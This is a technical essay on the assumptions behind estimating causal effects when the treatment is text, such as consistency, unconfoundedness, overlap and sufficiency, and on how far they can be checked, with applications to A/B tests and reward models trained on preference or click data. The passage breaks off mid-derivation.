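# Can causal assumptions be verified when the treatment is free text?

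## Causal effects of text and what it means to verify an assumption

In a text-as-treatment study, the cause of interest is a text, or a feature of a text, that someone reads. Political scientists have used this design to study which candidate biographies appeal to voters, and other researchers have used it to study which product descriptions sell. The outcome is what the reader does next, such as voting, buying, rating or replying. Because a person can read a text for the first time only once, researchers compare different readers of different texts, and they need assumptions to interpret the difference as a causal effect. These assumptions come from econometrics and statistics, where the treatment is usually something like a drug, a price or a training course. Text is harder to handle because it has many features at once and no one has a complete list of them.

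The choice of what to adjust for can change the estimated effect considerably. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) used 4,000 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to study whether politeness made a response within 15 days more likely. The raw comparison put the benefit of politeness at 3.0 percentage points. Adjusting for the product and the company raised the estimate to 4.0. The full method, which also adjusts for the rest of the wording and corrects some of the politeness labels, raised it to 10.3. We can't tell from the complaints alone which estimate is right, and there was no experiment to check them against.

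### Potential outcomes

Take a complaint letter to a bank, in a polite and an impolite version, and a clerk who either replies or does not. For clerk $i$ and letter $x$, write $Y_i(x)=1$ if the clerk would reply on reading $x$, and $0$ if not. These are potential outcomes, one for every letter the clerk might have received. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, use the same notation for texts in general. The effect of politeness on this clerk is

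$$Y_i(\text{polite version}) - Y_i(\text{impolite version}).$$

It equals 1 for a clerk who answers only courteous customers, 0 for one who answers everyone or no one, and −1 for one who answers only angry customers.

The clerk reads only one version, so we never observe one of the two numbers. Every method in this field substitutes the behaviour of other clerks who read other letters, and then takes averages. The assumptions are meant to justify that substitution.

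### The codebook function

To compare polite letters with impolite ones, a researcher needs a rule for deciding which are polite. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, call this rule the codebook function, $g$. It maps a whole text to the measured feature, $T = g(X)$, which here is 1 for polite and 0 for not polite. Their example reduces a candidate's biography to whether the candidate is a lawyer. A researcher could apply that rule by reading each biography, or by searching for "attorney" and "law school". There is no single correct $g$, and changing the rule changes the treatment. For example, a study that counts the word "please" estimates a different effect from one that uses a classifier fitted to human judgements of courtesy.

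Researchers often derive $g$ from the same texts they analyse. Egami and colleagues object that a different random assignment of treatments would have led to a different $g$, perhaps even with different categories, so the estimate has no fixed target. They propose splitting the data, choosing $g$ using one part and estimating the effect on the other.

The politeness that $g$ measures could also be the tone the writer intends, the tone the clerk perceives or the label the classifier assigns, and the three can disagree. Pryzant and colleagues assume that intention and perception agree. They prove that mistakes in the label only shrink the estimated effect towards zero, provided that the analyst adjusts for the rest of the text, the classifier is more accurate than chance, and politeness never helps in some letters while hurting in others. The shrinkage can be severe. In their simulations, no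 method easily recovered the true effect once the label was less than 80 percent accurate.

### Three different effects

"The effect of a polite letter" can mean at least three things. The first is the effect of sending one exact letter rather than another, $E[Y(x)] - E[Y(x')]$. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, grant that this quantity is well defined but see little use in it. Most exact texts occur only once, so there is nothing in the data to compare, and even a perfect answer would help little, since the bank's customers cannot all send the same letter. Wibisono and Wang's example is an instructor who is rewriting a course description to attract more students and needs to know which features to change.

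The natural effect of a feature is its effect together with whatever usually accompanies it. If $P_1$ is the distribution of polite letters as people actually write them, $P_0$ that of impolite letters, and $\mu(P)$ the average response to letters drawn at random from $P$, then Lin and colleagues define it as

$$\tau_{\text{natural}} = \mu(P_1) - \mu(P_0).$$

The isolated effect is the effect of changing one feature while the rest of the text keeps the same distribution. Write $Z$ for the other features of the letter and $P^*$ for the distribution chosen for them. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, give the definition

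$$\tau_{\text{isolated}} = E_{Z \sim P^*}\big[\,Y(T=1, Z) - Y(T=0, Z)\,\big].$$

An invented example shows how much the natural and isolated effects of politeness can differ. Suppose that an impolite letter without an account number gets a reply 30 percent of the time, that politeness adds 10 percentage points, and that quoting the account number adds 40. Suppose also that 80 percent of polite writers quote the number and only 30 percent of impolite writers do. Polite letters then get a reply 72 percent of the time and impolite letters 42 percent. The isolated effect of politeness is 10 points, but the natural effect is 30, because it includes another 20 points from polite writers quoting the account number more often.

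The choice of $P^*$ matters whenever the effect of one feature depends on another. If politeness adds 20 points when the clerk can find the account and nothing otherwise, the isolated effect is 11 points in a pile of letters that is half polite, where 55 percent quote the number. It is 16 points over the content that polite letters typically have. Lin and colleagues supply estimators for both choices, and a study that reports "the" isolated effect should state which $P^*$ it used.

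The right target depends on the use. Someone advising customers needs the isolated effect, because adding a "thank you" to a letter does not add an account number. As Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) explain in *The Confounder Trap*, a plain randomised experiment that compares averages gives the natural effect, which is the effect of exposure to documents that have the feature, including their other features. There is a case for settling for the natural effect. Lin and colleagues deliberately chose natural effects in *Text-Transport*, arguing that optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion and that it is hard to say what optimism without it would be. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) formalise the same worry as a condition called separability, which requires that the feature of interest can be changed without changing the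 other features that affect the outcome. They admit that this is "challenging to verify statistically". Separability plainly holds for politeness and account numbers, but it is doubtful for politeness and warmth, where the isolated effect may therefore not be a meaningful target.

### Two ways in for confounding

Confounding arises when something other than the treatment differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. When the treatment is text, confounding can come from the readers or from the texts themselves.

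Assignment confounding is bias that arises when the readers who saw one kind of text differ from those who saw another. For example, the bank might send letters from its wealthier customers, who happen to write more politely, to a desk with more staff, where clerks have time to answer. Lin and colleagues mention that political affiliation, age and mood can affect both what people choose to read and how they react to it.

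Within-text confounding is bias that arises when the feature of interest occurs together with other features of the same text that also affect the outcome. The account number is an example, and it would bias the estimate even if every clerk were identical. Assigning letters at random prevents bias from differences between clerks, but not from the account number. As *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) points out, random assignment determines who gets which letter, not which features occur together within it.

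### The assumptions and their formulas

$C$ is what the analyst knows about the readers. From here on, $Z$ covers every feature of the letter other than politeness that affects the reply. Nobody can write $Z$ down in full, so the analyst represents the text with a list of numbers $B$, such as topic shares or a language model's embedding. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), for example, uses an embedding meant to capture a text's length, basic content and style. $Y_i(t)$ is short for $Y_i(t, Z_i)$, the reply to clerk $i$'s own letter if its politeness were set to $t$ and everything else stayed the same.

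Consistency is the assumption that the outcome on record is the potential outcome of the treatment the reader actually got:

$$Y_i = Y_i(X_i), \qquad \text{and } Y_i = Y_i(t) \text{ whenever } T_i = t.$$

This is nearly trivial for whole texts, but for features it also requires that the treatment have no hidden versions. If clerks respond well to a brief "thank you" but badly to a paragraph of flattery, and $g$ labels both letters polite, then $Y_i(1)$ has no single value.

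Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, given what the analyst adjusts for, treatment is unrelated to the outcomes readers would have had under each treatment. It comes in a version for texts and a version for features:

$$Y_i(x) \perp X_i \mid C_i, \qquad\qquad Y_i(t) \perp T_i \mid C_i, Z_i, B_i.$$

Among clerks who work at the same desk and receive letters with the same content, those who get polite letters must be no more inclined to reply to begin with than those who get impolite ones.

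Overlap, also known as positivity, is the assumption that texts alike in everything the analyst adjusts for can occur both with and without the feature:

$$0 < P(T = 1 \mid B) < 1.$$

The probability in the middle is the propensity score. If every letter about a stolen card is impolite, the data hold no polite letter about a stolen card to compare it with. (For whole texts, where almost nothing recurs, overlap is hopeless from the start.)

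Sufficiency is the assumption that the representation holds everything in the text that affects the outcome, apart from the treatment itself. Neubrander and colleagues write it as

$$E[Y(t) \mid Z, B] = E[Y(t) \mid B].$$

If $B$ records a letter's topic and length but not its threat to sue, and clerks answer threats quickly, sufficiency fails. Papers give this problem different names. Lin and colleagues treat missing language as a failure of consistency, which is why they regard consistency as the hardest of their three assumptions.

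The exclusion restriction belongs to studies that use an instrument, a variable $V$ that shifts the treatment and is unrelated to hidden causes of the outcome. It is the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment:

$$Y_i(t, v) = Y_i(t, v') \quad \text{for all } t, v, v'.$$

Suppose the bank's complaint form shows the line "please be courteous" to a randomly chosen half of customers. The exclusion restriction fails if the line also makes customers write shorter letters and clerks prefer short letters. Imai and Nakamura instead study the effect of a feature as readers perceive it, and their instrument is the feature actually present in the text.

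With the instrument left aside, these assumptions turn a question about unseen outcomes into arithmetic on recorded ones. Neubrander and colleagues prove that under them the isolated effect, averaged over the texts in the study, is

$$\tau = E_B\big[\,E(Y \mid T=1, B) - E(Y \mid T=0, B)\,\big].$$

The argument takes three steps. Consistency lets the analyst treat the recorded replies to polite letters as values of $Y(1)$. Unconfoundedness and sufficiency make the average of $Y(1)$ among polite letters with a given $B$ equal to its average among all letters with that $B$. Overlap guarantees that each $B$ has letters of both kinds to average. In the first set of invented numbers above, if $B$ records whether a letter quotes the account number, the formula compares 80 percent with 70 percent among letters that quote it and 40 percent with 30 percent among letters that do not, which gives the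 isolated effect of 10 points. The formula also gives a number when the assumptions are false, and the analyst cannot tell from the number that they are false.

### Four standings an assumption can have

Verifying an assumption means showing that it holds. This is rarely possible when the treatment is text, but an assumption can still be better or worse supported in a given study.

Many assumptions have observable implications, so data can refute them. Overlap is the clearest case. Suppose a classifier that uses only $B$ to tell polite letters from impolite ones misclassifies 1 percent of new letters. Neubrander and colleagues prove a bound which implies that at most about 10 percent of letters can then have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9, so most letters have hardly any counterpart of the other kind. This result applies only to this particular $B$. A representation that left out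 the courteous phrases might have better overlap.

An assumption that survives such a test has been tested and not refuted. *Proximal causal inference with text data*, which uses text to build proxies for an unrecorded confounder, describes assumptions behind its method as untestable. It still provides a falsification check, based on an odds ratio, to tell the analyst when to proceed with the estimate. Passing the check is a reason to proceed, but it does not prove the assumptions.

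An assumption is secured by design when the researcher's own procedure makes it true. If letters are assigned to clerks at random, the clerks' habits can be related to the letters only by chance. Egami and colleagues note that proper randomisation guarantees this and also gives every treatment some chance of reaching a reader. The evidence for these assumptions is the record of the randomisation, not the replies. The way texts are represented can also secure an assumption. Wibisono and Wang require a numerical representation in which no two observed texts share a value, so no value can stand for two versions of the treatment. Almost no value then recurs, so they study features of texts instead of the texts themselves.

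Everything else is merely assumed. Sufficiency usually belongs in this category when the only data are old letters, because if $B$ leaves out the threat to sue, nothing in the data would reveal the omission. An analyst who has read the letters and knows the bank may still have good reasons to believe the assumption, and those reasons are worth considering, but they don't test it.

Passing a test does not verify an assumption, because the data can be exactly the same when the assumption is false. At the bank in the earlier example, politeness is worth 10 points, with or without an account number. At a hypothetical second bank, politeness has no effect, but half of the polite writers enclose a receipt, compared with a quarter of the impolite ones. A receipt is worth 40 points, and no one recorded the receipts. The gap between polite and impolite letters is again 10 points (40 × 0.25), and if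 the second bank's clerks are generally a little slower to reply, every recorded figure can match the first bank's. Any test that uses only the recorded data must then give the same result at both banks, however many letters are collected, even though sufficiency holds at the first and fails at the second.

Whether a diagnostic check reveals a failed assumption can depend on the estimator. Imai and Nakamura used a language model to write 4,000 candidate biographies and simulated the outcomes. In one scenario, they defined the treatment and a confounder by topics that shared most of their keywords, so separability was likely to fail. Every estimator they tried performed badly. With their own estimator, the control group's propensity scores clustered near zero, which an analyst would notice at once. With a competing estimator that draws its representation from BERT, an older language model,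 the scores under strong confounding spread over a wide range whether or not separability held. Imai and Nakamura conclude that extreme scores may not be a reliable diagnostic for that method.

### Reward models as studies of text

The same framework covers the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. A reward model scores answers, and developers fit it to comparisons in which a person reads a prompt $x$ with two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and marks the better one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the standard formula, which goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

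$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A response that scores one point above its rival should win about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts $r$ to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{w}) - r(x,y^{l})\big)$ over all comparisons, where $y^{w}$ is the winner and $y^{l}$ the loser. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. A response is a text treatment because someone reads it, and the recorded preference is the outcome. Both kinds of confounding can occur. If the longer answers in the data also tend to be the correct ones, the reward model may learn to reward length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example in which medical experts write specialised prompts, get answers full of jargon and prefer them. The reward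 model may then learn to score jargon highly for all users.

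## Checking how texts were assigned to readers

Assignment confounding occurs when the people who read one kind of text differ from the people who read another. The risk of it depends on who decided which reader got which text. Most of the data come from three ways of assigning texts.

Paid annotators usually read whatever a researcher or company sends them. Even if the sender assigns texts at random, the groups who rate different texts can come to differ afterwards. For example, if the platform lets people skip texts and easily offended annotators skip the abusive letters, the ratings of those letters will come from people who don't much mind abuse.

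People who rate a chatbot's answers to their own prompts have in effect chosen their own treatment. A doctor and a schoolchild ask about different things, get different answers and want different things from an answer. A difference in ratings between technical and simple answers may therefore come from differences between the people rating them.

Many users never rate anything, but the product records their clicks, copies and upvotes. These users chose both their prompts and whether to react. Someone may upvote only the answers that delight them, or copy code but not jokes.

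### Reading the assignment protocol

The easiest check is to read the protocol's description of how texts were assigned. It should state what the software randomised (people, browser sessions or page views), with what probabilities, and what could remove a reader from the data between assignment and response.

Some studies fail this check, including many so-called A/B tests on advertising platforms. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Power Analysis is Essential* that Google Ads is designed to show each ad to users who are more likely to click on it, so two versions of an ad reach different people even if the advertiser planned an even split. Braun and Schwartz (2024) argue that platforms have no incentive to let experimenters separate the effect of an ad's content from the effect of the algorithm's targeting.

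A sound protocol can also fail in practice. Upworthy, an American media site, tested competing headlines and images for its articles between 2013 and 2015. Its software picked a version at random for each browser session. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the results to other researchers in *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments*. Matias (2024) recalls that before the release, the team interviewed engineers, read the assignment code and ran simulations, and found no fault. Another researcher later noticed that in some experiments, the numbers of readers who saw each version were suspiciously unequal.

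*Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024) covers 7,004 experiments, 22 percent of the total, which ran between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. The team suspects that the problem came from a web cache, an outside service that stored copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. Upworthy's own software was still choosing headlines at random, but the cache probably served one version to everyone until the stored copy expired, which no review of Upworthy's code could have revealed. The correction advises researchers to exclude all experiments from that period from causal analyses.

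### Comparing arm sizes with the plan

A simple count exposed the Upworthy problem. If the protocol sends a share $p$ of $n$ readers to one arm, and $n_1$ readers turn up there, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{n_1 - np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}.$$

Kohavi and colleagues apply this test to an advertising study that compared ads with rounded and sharp-angled shapes. (The treatment was an image, but the arithmetic is the same for texts.) The plan was an even split. The rounded ads got 65,495 impressions and the sharp-angled ones 83,331, a total of 148,826, so each arm should have had about 74,413. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{148{,}826 \times 0.25}$, or about 193. With independent random assignment, each arm's count would fall within about 380 of the expected number in 19 experiments out of 20. The sharp-angled ads exceeded it by 8,918, so $z$ is about 46. Kohavi and colleagues put the probability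 of such a split at around $10^{-460}$. The original study had stated that Google Ads did not randomise.

A single mismatch means much less in a large archive. At a threshold of 1 percent, about 325 of Upworthy's 32,487 experiments would fail even with perfect randomisation. Matias's team instead relied on the pattern of imbalances, which fell within a particular period and varied in size with the hour at which Upworthy had published the experiment. This pattern fits a cache that switched versions whenever a copy expired.

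Arms can also be unequal when assignment worked correctly. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide on the website of the experimentation specialist Lukas Vermeer, describes a page that took about five seconds longer to load, which disrupted visitor tracking. A long text could also disrupt tracking if impatient readers leave before the software records them. The readers who remain in that arm would then be more patient than those in the other, even though assignment was random.

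Arms of equal size don't show that assignment was random either. Suppose a cache had served one headline all morning and another all afternoon. With steady traffic, the arms would be the same size, but one would contain morning readers and the other afternoon readers. Counting the readers in each arm hour by hour would reveal this.

Researchers who had published causal findings from the Upworthy archive repeated their analyses without the suspect experiments, and none of the findings changed materially. But as Matias points out, a few thousand experiments could hardly overturn a result based on more than twenty-five thousand. A broken randomiser could still overturn the result of a single study, because there are no other experiments to outweigh it.

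### Testing balance on reader traits

If the arm sizes are as planned, the analyst can compare the readers themselves. For a trait $C$, such as age, the usual measure is the standardised difference

$$d = \frac{\bar{C}_1 - \bar{C}_0}{s},$$

where $\bar{C}_1$ and $\bar{C}_0$ are the averages in the two arms and $s$ is the standard deviation. If annotators average 41 years in one arm and 38 in the other, with a standard deviation of 12, then $d$ is 0.25. With 1,000 annotators in each arm, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.045, so a gap of this size points to a fault. An analyst who tests twenty traits should still expect about one of them to look significant at the 5 percent level by luck.

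Some data sets don't allow this check. The Upworthy archive contains no records of individual readers, which protects their privacy but prevents researchers from comparing their traits. Upworthy's staff believed that readers could differ considerably between experiments. An article about a celebrity, for example, might draw mostly that celebrity's fans for a day. Researchers should therefore compare headlines only within an experiment, where the randomisation took place.

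Passing a balance test is no evidence about traits that nobody recorded. Suppose that 1,000 people choose to read a charity's emotional appeal and another 1,000 choose its factual appeal. Both groups are half women and have the same spread of ages, so the balance table shows no difference between them. But 70 percent of those who chose the emotional appeal already supported the cause, compared with 40 percent of the others, and the charity didn't record this. Supporters donate 20 percent of the time and everyone else 5 percent, whichever appeal they read. As a result, 15.5 percent of the emotional appeal's readers donate and 11 percent of the factual appeal's readers do, a gap of 4.5 percentage points even though the choice of appeal has no effect on anyone.

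The difference between two groups always splits into an effect and a difference between the readers:

$$E[Y \mid T{=}1] - E[Y \mid T{=}0] = E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid T{=}1] + \big(E[Y(0) \mid T{=}1] - E[Y(0) \mid T{=}0]\big).$$

In the charity example, the first term on the right is zero and the bracket is 4.5 points. The bracket includes what readers of the emotional appeal would have done after reading the factual one, which nobody observes. A balance test compares the groups on $C$ instead. Balance on age and sex makes the bracket zero only if no other difference between the groups affects donations.

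Balance tests are more useful when texts were assigned at random. Randomisation makes supporters equally common in both arms on average, even if nobody recorded who they were, and the test helps to show whether the randomisation worked. Without randomisation, passing the test is evidence of balance only on the traits in the table and, to some extent, on others closely correlated with them.

### Placebo outcomes and negative controls

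An analyst can also look for hidden differences between readers by testing for an effect on a placebo outcome, which is something the text cannot have changed, usually because it happened before anyone read it. The charity could compare how many people in each group donated last year. If supporters gave at the same rates then, the groups would differ by 4.5 points before either appeal went out. That gap must come from differences between the readers, so the charity would have reason not to credit the emotional appeal with this year's difference.

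Placebo outcomes are one kind of negative control. Another kind keeps the real outcome and replaces the treatment with one that could not have affected it. For chatbot ratings, an analyst could test whether the amount of jargon in the answers a person gets next month predicts the ratings they give this week. Next month's answers can't affect this week's ratings, so if the two are correlated, one likely reason is that people who ask technical questions also rate differently. Another possible reason is that this week's ratings affect the later answers, since someone who enjoyed a technical answer this week may ask more technical questions next month. A placebo outcome measured before the first text avoids that problem.

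These checks can uncover traits that nobody recorded, which a balance test can't do, but they detect only traits that affect the placebo. If many people became supporters because of last week's news, last year's donations may match perfectly while this year's comparison is badly biased.

The placebo test is also easier to pass with a small sample. With 200 readers in each group and a donation rate of about 10 percent, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 6 points. A measured gap of zero last year would be compatible with a true gap of 4.5 points, which would account for the entire apparent effect. The analyst should report the confidence interval for the placebo difference, since "no significant difference" may mean only that the study was small.

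### Training on randomly assigned texts

Random assignment can help with training a language model as well as with estimating effects. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, propose a method called causal preference optimisation. It uses data in which each person reads a text and gives a numerical response, such as a rating. Let $g(x)$ be the average response if everyone in the population read text $x$, and let $P^f(x)$ be the probability that language model $f$ writes it. The goal is to find the model with the highest value

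$$V(f) = E_{X \sim P^f}[g(X)].$$

The texts in the data follow a different distribution, $P^R$, which the randomisation fixed. The method corrects for this by giving each response the weight $w_i = P^f(X_i)/P^R(X_i)$ before averaging:

$$\hat V(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i Y_i.$$

Suppose there are only two texts, a researcher hands them out equally often, and readers rate them 6 and 3 on average. For a language model that writes the better text 80 percent of the time, the weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and the estimate is (1.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3)/2 = 5.4, which is the average rating the model's texts would get. If readers had chosen their own texts, the averages of 6 and 3 could reflect differences between the readers who chose each text, and weighting would not correct for that.

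The weights can vary wildly, which makes the estimate noisy. Lin and colleagues therefore add an outcome model $\hat g$, which predicts the response from the text:

$$\hat V_{DR}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(Y_i - \hat g(X_i)\big) + E_{X \sim P^f}[\hat g(X)].$$

The second term is the predicted value of the model's texts, and the first uses the randomised data to correct the predictions. This version is doubly robust, so it is unbiased if either the assignment probabilities or the outcome model is right. If the probabilities are known, a developer can therefore fit $\hat g$ to confounded data without biasing the estimate.

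To test this, Lin and colleagues used an experiment in which people read texts about the Hong Kong protests of 2019–2020 and then rated, from 0 to 100, how far the United States should support Hong Kong. They fitted the outcome model to a copy of the data with the sign of every response reversed, so the most persuasive texts appeared to be the least persuasive. A language model trained on the outcome model alone, as in normal reward-model training, got significantly worse. The doubly robust version improved, and Lin and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

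Lin and colleagues found that estimated assignment probabilities worked better in practice than the known ones. The proof doesn't fully explain this result, because the estimates came from a fine-tuned language model and so neither of the two conditions held exactly. GPT-4 picked the winning texts, and its agreement with human judges was low (0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although the humans agreed with each other even less (0.17).

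Lin and colleagues also treat crowdsourced data sets in general as randomised experiments, reasoning that platforms assign texts to annotators at random. An analyst should confirm this for each data set, including whether annotators could skip texts. When assignment was not random, the method needs an outcome model that accounts for every confounder, and they acknowledge that the full set is rarely known for text. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for preference data that guards against errors in the preference model or in the reference policy, the language model that training starts from. These safeguards do not remove the bias that arises when users choose their own prompts.

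### When users write their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, whose medical example appeared earlier, carry the standard assumptions over to preference data. Write $L(x,y,y')$ for the choice that a person would make between responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$. The prompt and the two responses are now the treatment and the choice is the outcome, so unconfoundedness becomes

$$L(x,y,y') \perp (X,Y,Y') \mid C.$$

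This is doubtful if people write their own prompts, unless the recorded traits $C$ include what they wanted from the answer. The consistency assumption stays the same, and the overlap assumption now applies to combinations of user, prompt and response.

They tested this with HH-RLHF, a public data set from the AI company Anthropic in which some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. Each simulated user has one of these two objectives, and the type of prompt matches the user's objective with probability $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.5$ the type of prompt is unrelated to the objective. At $\rho = 1$ every user writes the type of prompt that matches their objective.

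Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared a standard reward model, a model with a separate output for each objective, and an adversarial version of the second model, trained to keep the user's objective out of its internal representation. The hard cases are mismatched, such as when a user who cares about harmlessness writes an ordinary request for help. At $\rho = 1$, accuracy on these cases dropped to just below 55 percent, where guessing would get 50. Training at $\rho = 1$ includes no mismatched cases, so overlap also fails, and a larger sample of the same kind would not help.

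The experiment was also easier than real life because the objective was on record. A company with ordinary chat logs rarely knows what each user wanted, so it can't adjust for that or even measure $\rho$. It could break the link by asking people to rate answers to randomly chosen prompts that others wrote, but these raters may misjudge what the original user needed.

### When users choose whether to react

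In March 2026, Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM*, proposed a method for what they call observational reward modelling, which means fitting a reward model to clicks, copies and upvotes. They address two problems. The feedback contains errors, which the method handles with a loss function that models how the errors arise. People also react mainly to responses they feel strongly about. For this, the method estimates the probability that a user gives feedback on a response and uses it to reweight the data. (They call this probability a propensity score too, but it concerns reacting to a text and not the text's features.)

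The standard form of this correction is easy to state. Let $R_i = 1$ if the user reacted to response $i$, let $e(X_i)$ be the probability of a reaction to a response like that, and let $\ell_i$ be the reward model's error on it. The weighted average error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i\,\ell_i}{e(X_i)}.$$

If users react to 20 percent of coding answers and 2 percent of casual conversation, weighting each reaction to code by 5 and each reaction to conversation by 50 restores the original mix of the two.

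The correction works if every kind of response has some chance of a reaction, the estimated chances are right, and, for a given kind of response, the people who react have the same preferences as the people who stay silent. The last condition is the hardest to believe. Suppose 600 of an answer's 1,000 readers like it and 400 don't, and that 10 percent of the satisfied readers vote compared with 30 percent of the dissatisfied ones. The log then contains 60 upvotes and 120 downvotes. The overall chance of voting is 18 percent, and weighting every vote by 1/0.18 leaves the share of upvotes at a third, although 60 percent of readers liked the answer. The right weights are 10 for an upvote and 3.3 for a downvote, but to find them we would need to know what the silent readers thought.

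Wang and colleagues report large gains on two safety benchmarks, 49.2 percent on WildGuardMix and 32.7 percent on HarmBench, but better benchmark scores don't show that the estimated probabilities of feedback are correct.

Copies and clicks are harder still, because silence is ambiguous. A companion method, ImplicitRM, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treats a copy as the product of two hidden variables:

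$$Y = Y^* \cdot T,$$

where $Y^* = 1$ if the user likes the answer and $T = 1$ if the user is inclined to act. Someone who doesn't copy may dislike the answer, may like it and not bother, or both dislike it and be unlikely to act anyway. ImplicitRM estimates the probability of each case and trains the reward model accordingly. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting objective is unbiased if those estimated probabilities equal the true ones.

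Copy data alone can't show how many readers like a kind of answer and how many of those act on it by copying. If 20 percent of readers copy it, perhaps 40 percent like it and half of those copy it, or 80 percent like it and a quarter of those copy it. Both explanations fit the log equally well. ImplicitRM's formulas are also symmetric in liking and acting, so swapping the two estimates leaves the fit unchanged. Separating liking from acting requires something besides the copy data, such as restrictions on the form of the estimates.

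In experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set about safety, ImplicitRM's scores explained 79 percent of the variation in people's true preferences, compared with 55 percent for a model that treated a lack of feedback as dislike. On HelpSteer, which covers helpfulness, the figures were 31 and 12 percent. But Wang and colleagues simulated the copying, starting from data sets in which people had stated their preferences. They could therefore check the results against those preferences, which a company with real logs can't do. The method also assumes that copying always means approval, so it would count a user who copies a bad answer to complain about it as satisfied.

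A company could get better evidence by asking a random sample of users to rate an answer, whether or not they had reacted to it. The company would then know each user's chance of being asked, and could compare the ratings from users who had not reacted with the reward model's scores. Some people would decline, and their preferences would remain unknown, but the company would know how many had declined.

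## Checking overlap between texts with and without a feature

Even when letters are assigned at random, polite ones may quote account numbers more often than impolite ones. To separate the effect of politeness from that of quoting account numbers, an analyst needs overlap, meaning polite and impolite letters that are otherwise alike. Whether such letters exist depends on which other features the analyst compares.

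### Adjusting for the whole text

It may seem safest to adjust for every word, because then the analyst can't have missed anything in the letter. But the codebook function computes politeness from the words, so

$$P(T=1 \mid X=x) = g(x) \in \{0,1\}.$$

Given its words, every letter has a propensity score of exactly 0 or 1, because no impolite letter has the same words as a polite one. Collecting more letters won't change this. A detailed embedding has nearly the same problem. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues could almost always predict a feature of a text from its full embedding.

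Knowing how a language model generated the texts doesn't help. Suppose a model wrote the letters and the researcher recorded the probability of each one. Every letter then had some chance of appearing, so overlap between whole letters holds on paper. But if a letter has 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model chose each with probability 0.5, the probability of the whole letter is

$$0.5^{200} \approx 6 \times 10^{-61}.$$

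The researcher will never see that letter twice. Weighting each reply by the inverse of its letter's probability would multiply a single clerk's reply by more than $10^{60}$. The ratio weights in causal preference optimisation stay manageable only while the language model writes texts similar to those in the data. However the letter was produced, its words still determine how polite it is.

The analyst therefore has to adjust for something less than the whole text, the representation $B$.

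### More features, less overlap

Adjusting for more features makes it more believable that nothing important is missing. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out what this costs. They study strict overlap, which requires every propensity score $e(B) = P(T=1 \mid B)$ to stay at least a fixed distance $\eta$ from 0 and 1:

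$$\eta \le e(B) \le 1-\eta.$$

Without enough overlap, a few letters can dominate the estimate. A polite letter with a propensity score of 0.001 represents 1,000 similar letters, so the clerk's reply to it counts 1,000 times.

If $\eta = 0.1$ and half of all letters are polite, overlap requires the odds of politeness to stay between 1 to 9 and 9 to 1 for every combination of features. A letter with 46 independent cues that favor politeness exceeds the upper limit even if each cue multiplies the odds by only 1.05.

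D'Amour and colleagues turn the limit on the odds into a limit on how far the two groups of letters can differ on average. Let $B$ have $p$ features, and let $\mu_{1k}$ and $\mu_{0k}$ be the averages of feature $k$ among polite and impolite letters. With equal numbers of each,

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\left|\mu_{1k}-\mu_{0k}\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{p}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4}.$$

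Each group has a direction in which its features vary most, and $\lambda$ is the smaller of the two groups' variances in those directions. The proof uses the limit on the odds to bound the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It then uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to turn this into a bound on the averages.

For uncorrelated features with a standard deviation of 1, $\lambda$ is 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, the upper limit on the average gap is 2.7 standard deviations for one feature, 0.27 for 100 features, and less than 0.1 for 768, a common embedding size. A few features can still differ a lot, but most must be almost perfectly balanced before any adjustment.

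Strong correlations between the features loosen the limit because they make $\lambda$ grow with $p$. An embedding whose 768 numbers mostly reflect a letter's topic and length could still satisfy strict overlap. But if even one feature follows a normal distribution in both groups, strict overlap requires the two distributions to be identical. Otherwise, almost all the letters at one extreme would belong to one group.

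These results concern the whole population of letters, so a larger sample doesn't relax them.

### What a classifier's error shows

An analyst can test overlap by training a classifier to predict politeness from $B$. Let $R$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. For a letter with propensity score $e$, the best guess is the more likely label, and it is wrong with probability $\min(e, 1-e)$. Averaging over letters gives

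$$R = E\big[\min(e(B),\,1-e(B))\big].$$

Each letter with a score between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ contributes at least $\alpha$ to this average, and the others contribute at least zero. So $R$ is at least $\alpha$ times the share of letters in that range, or

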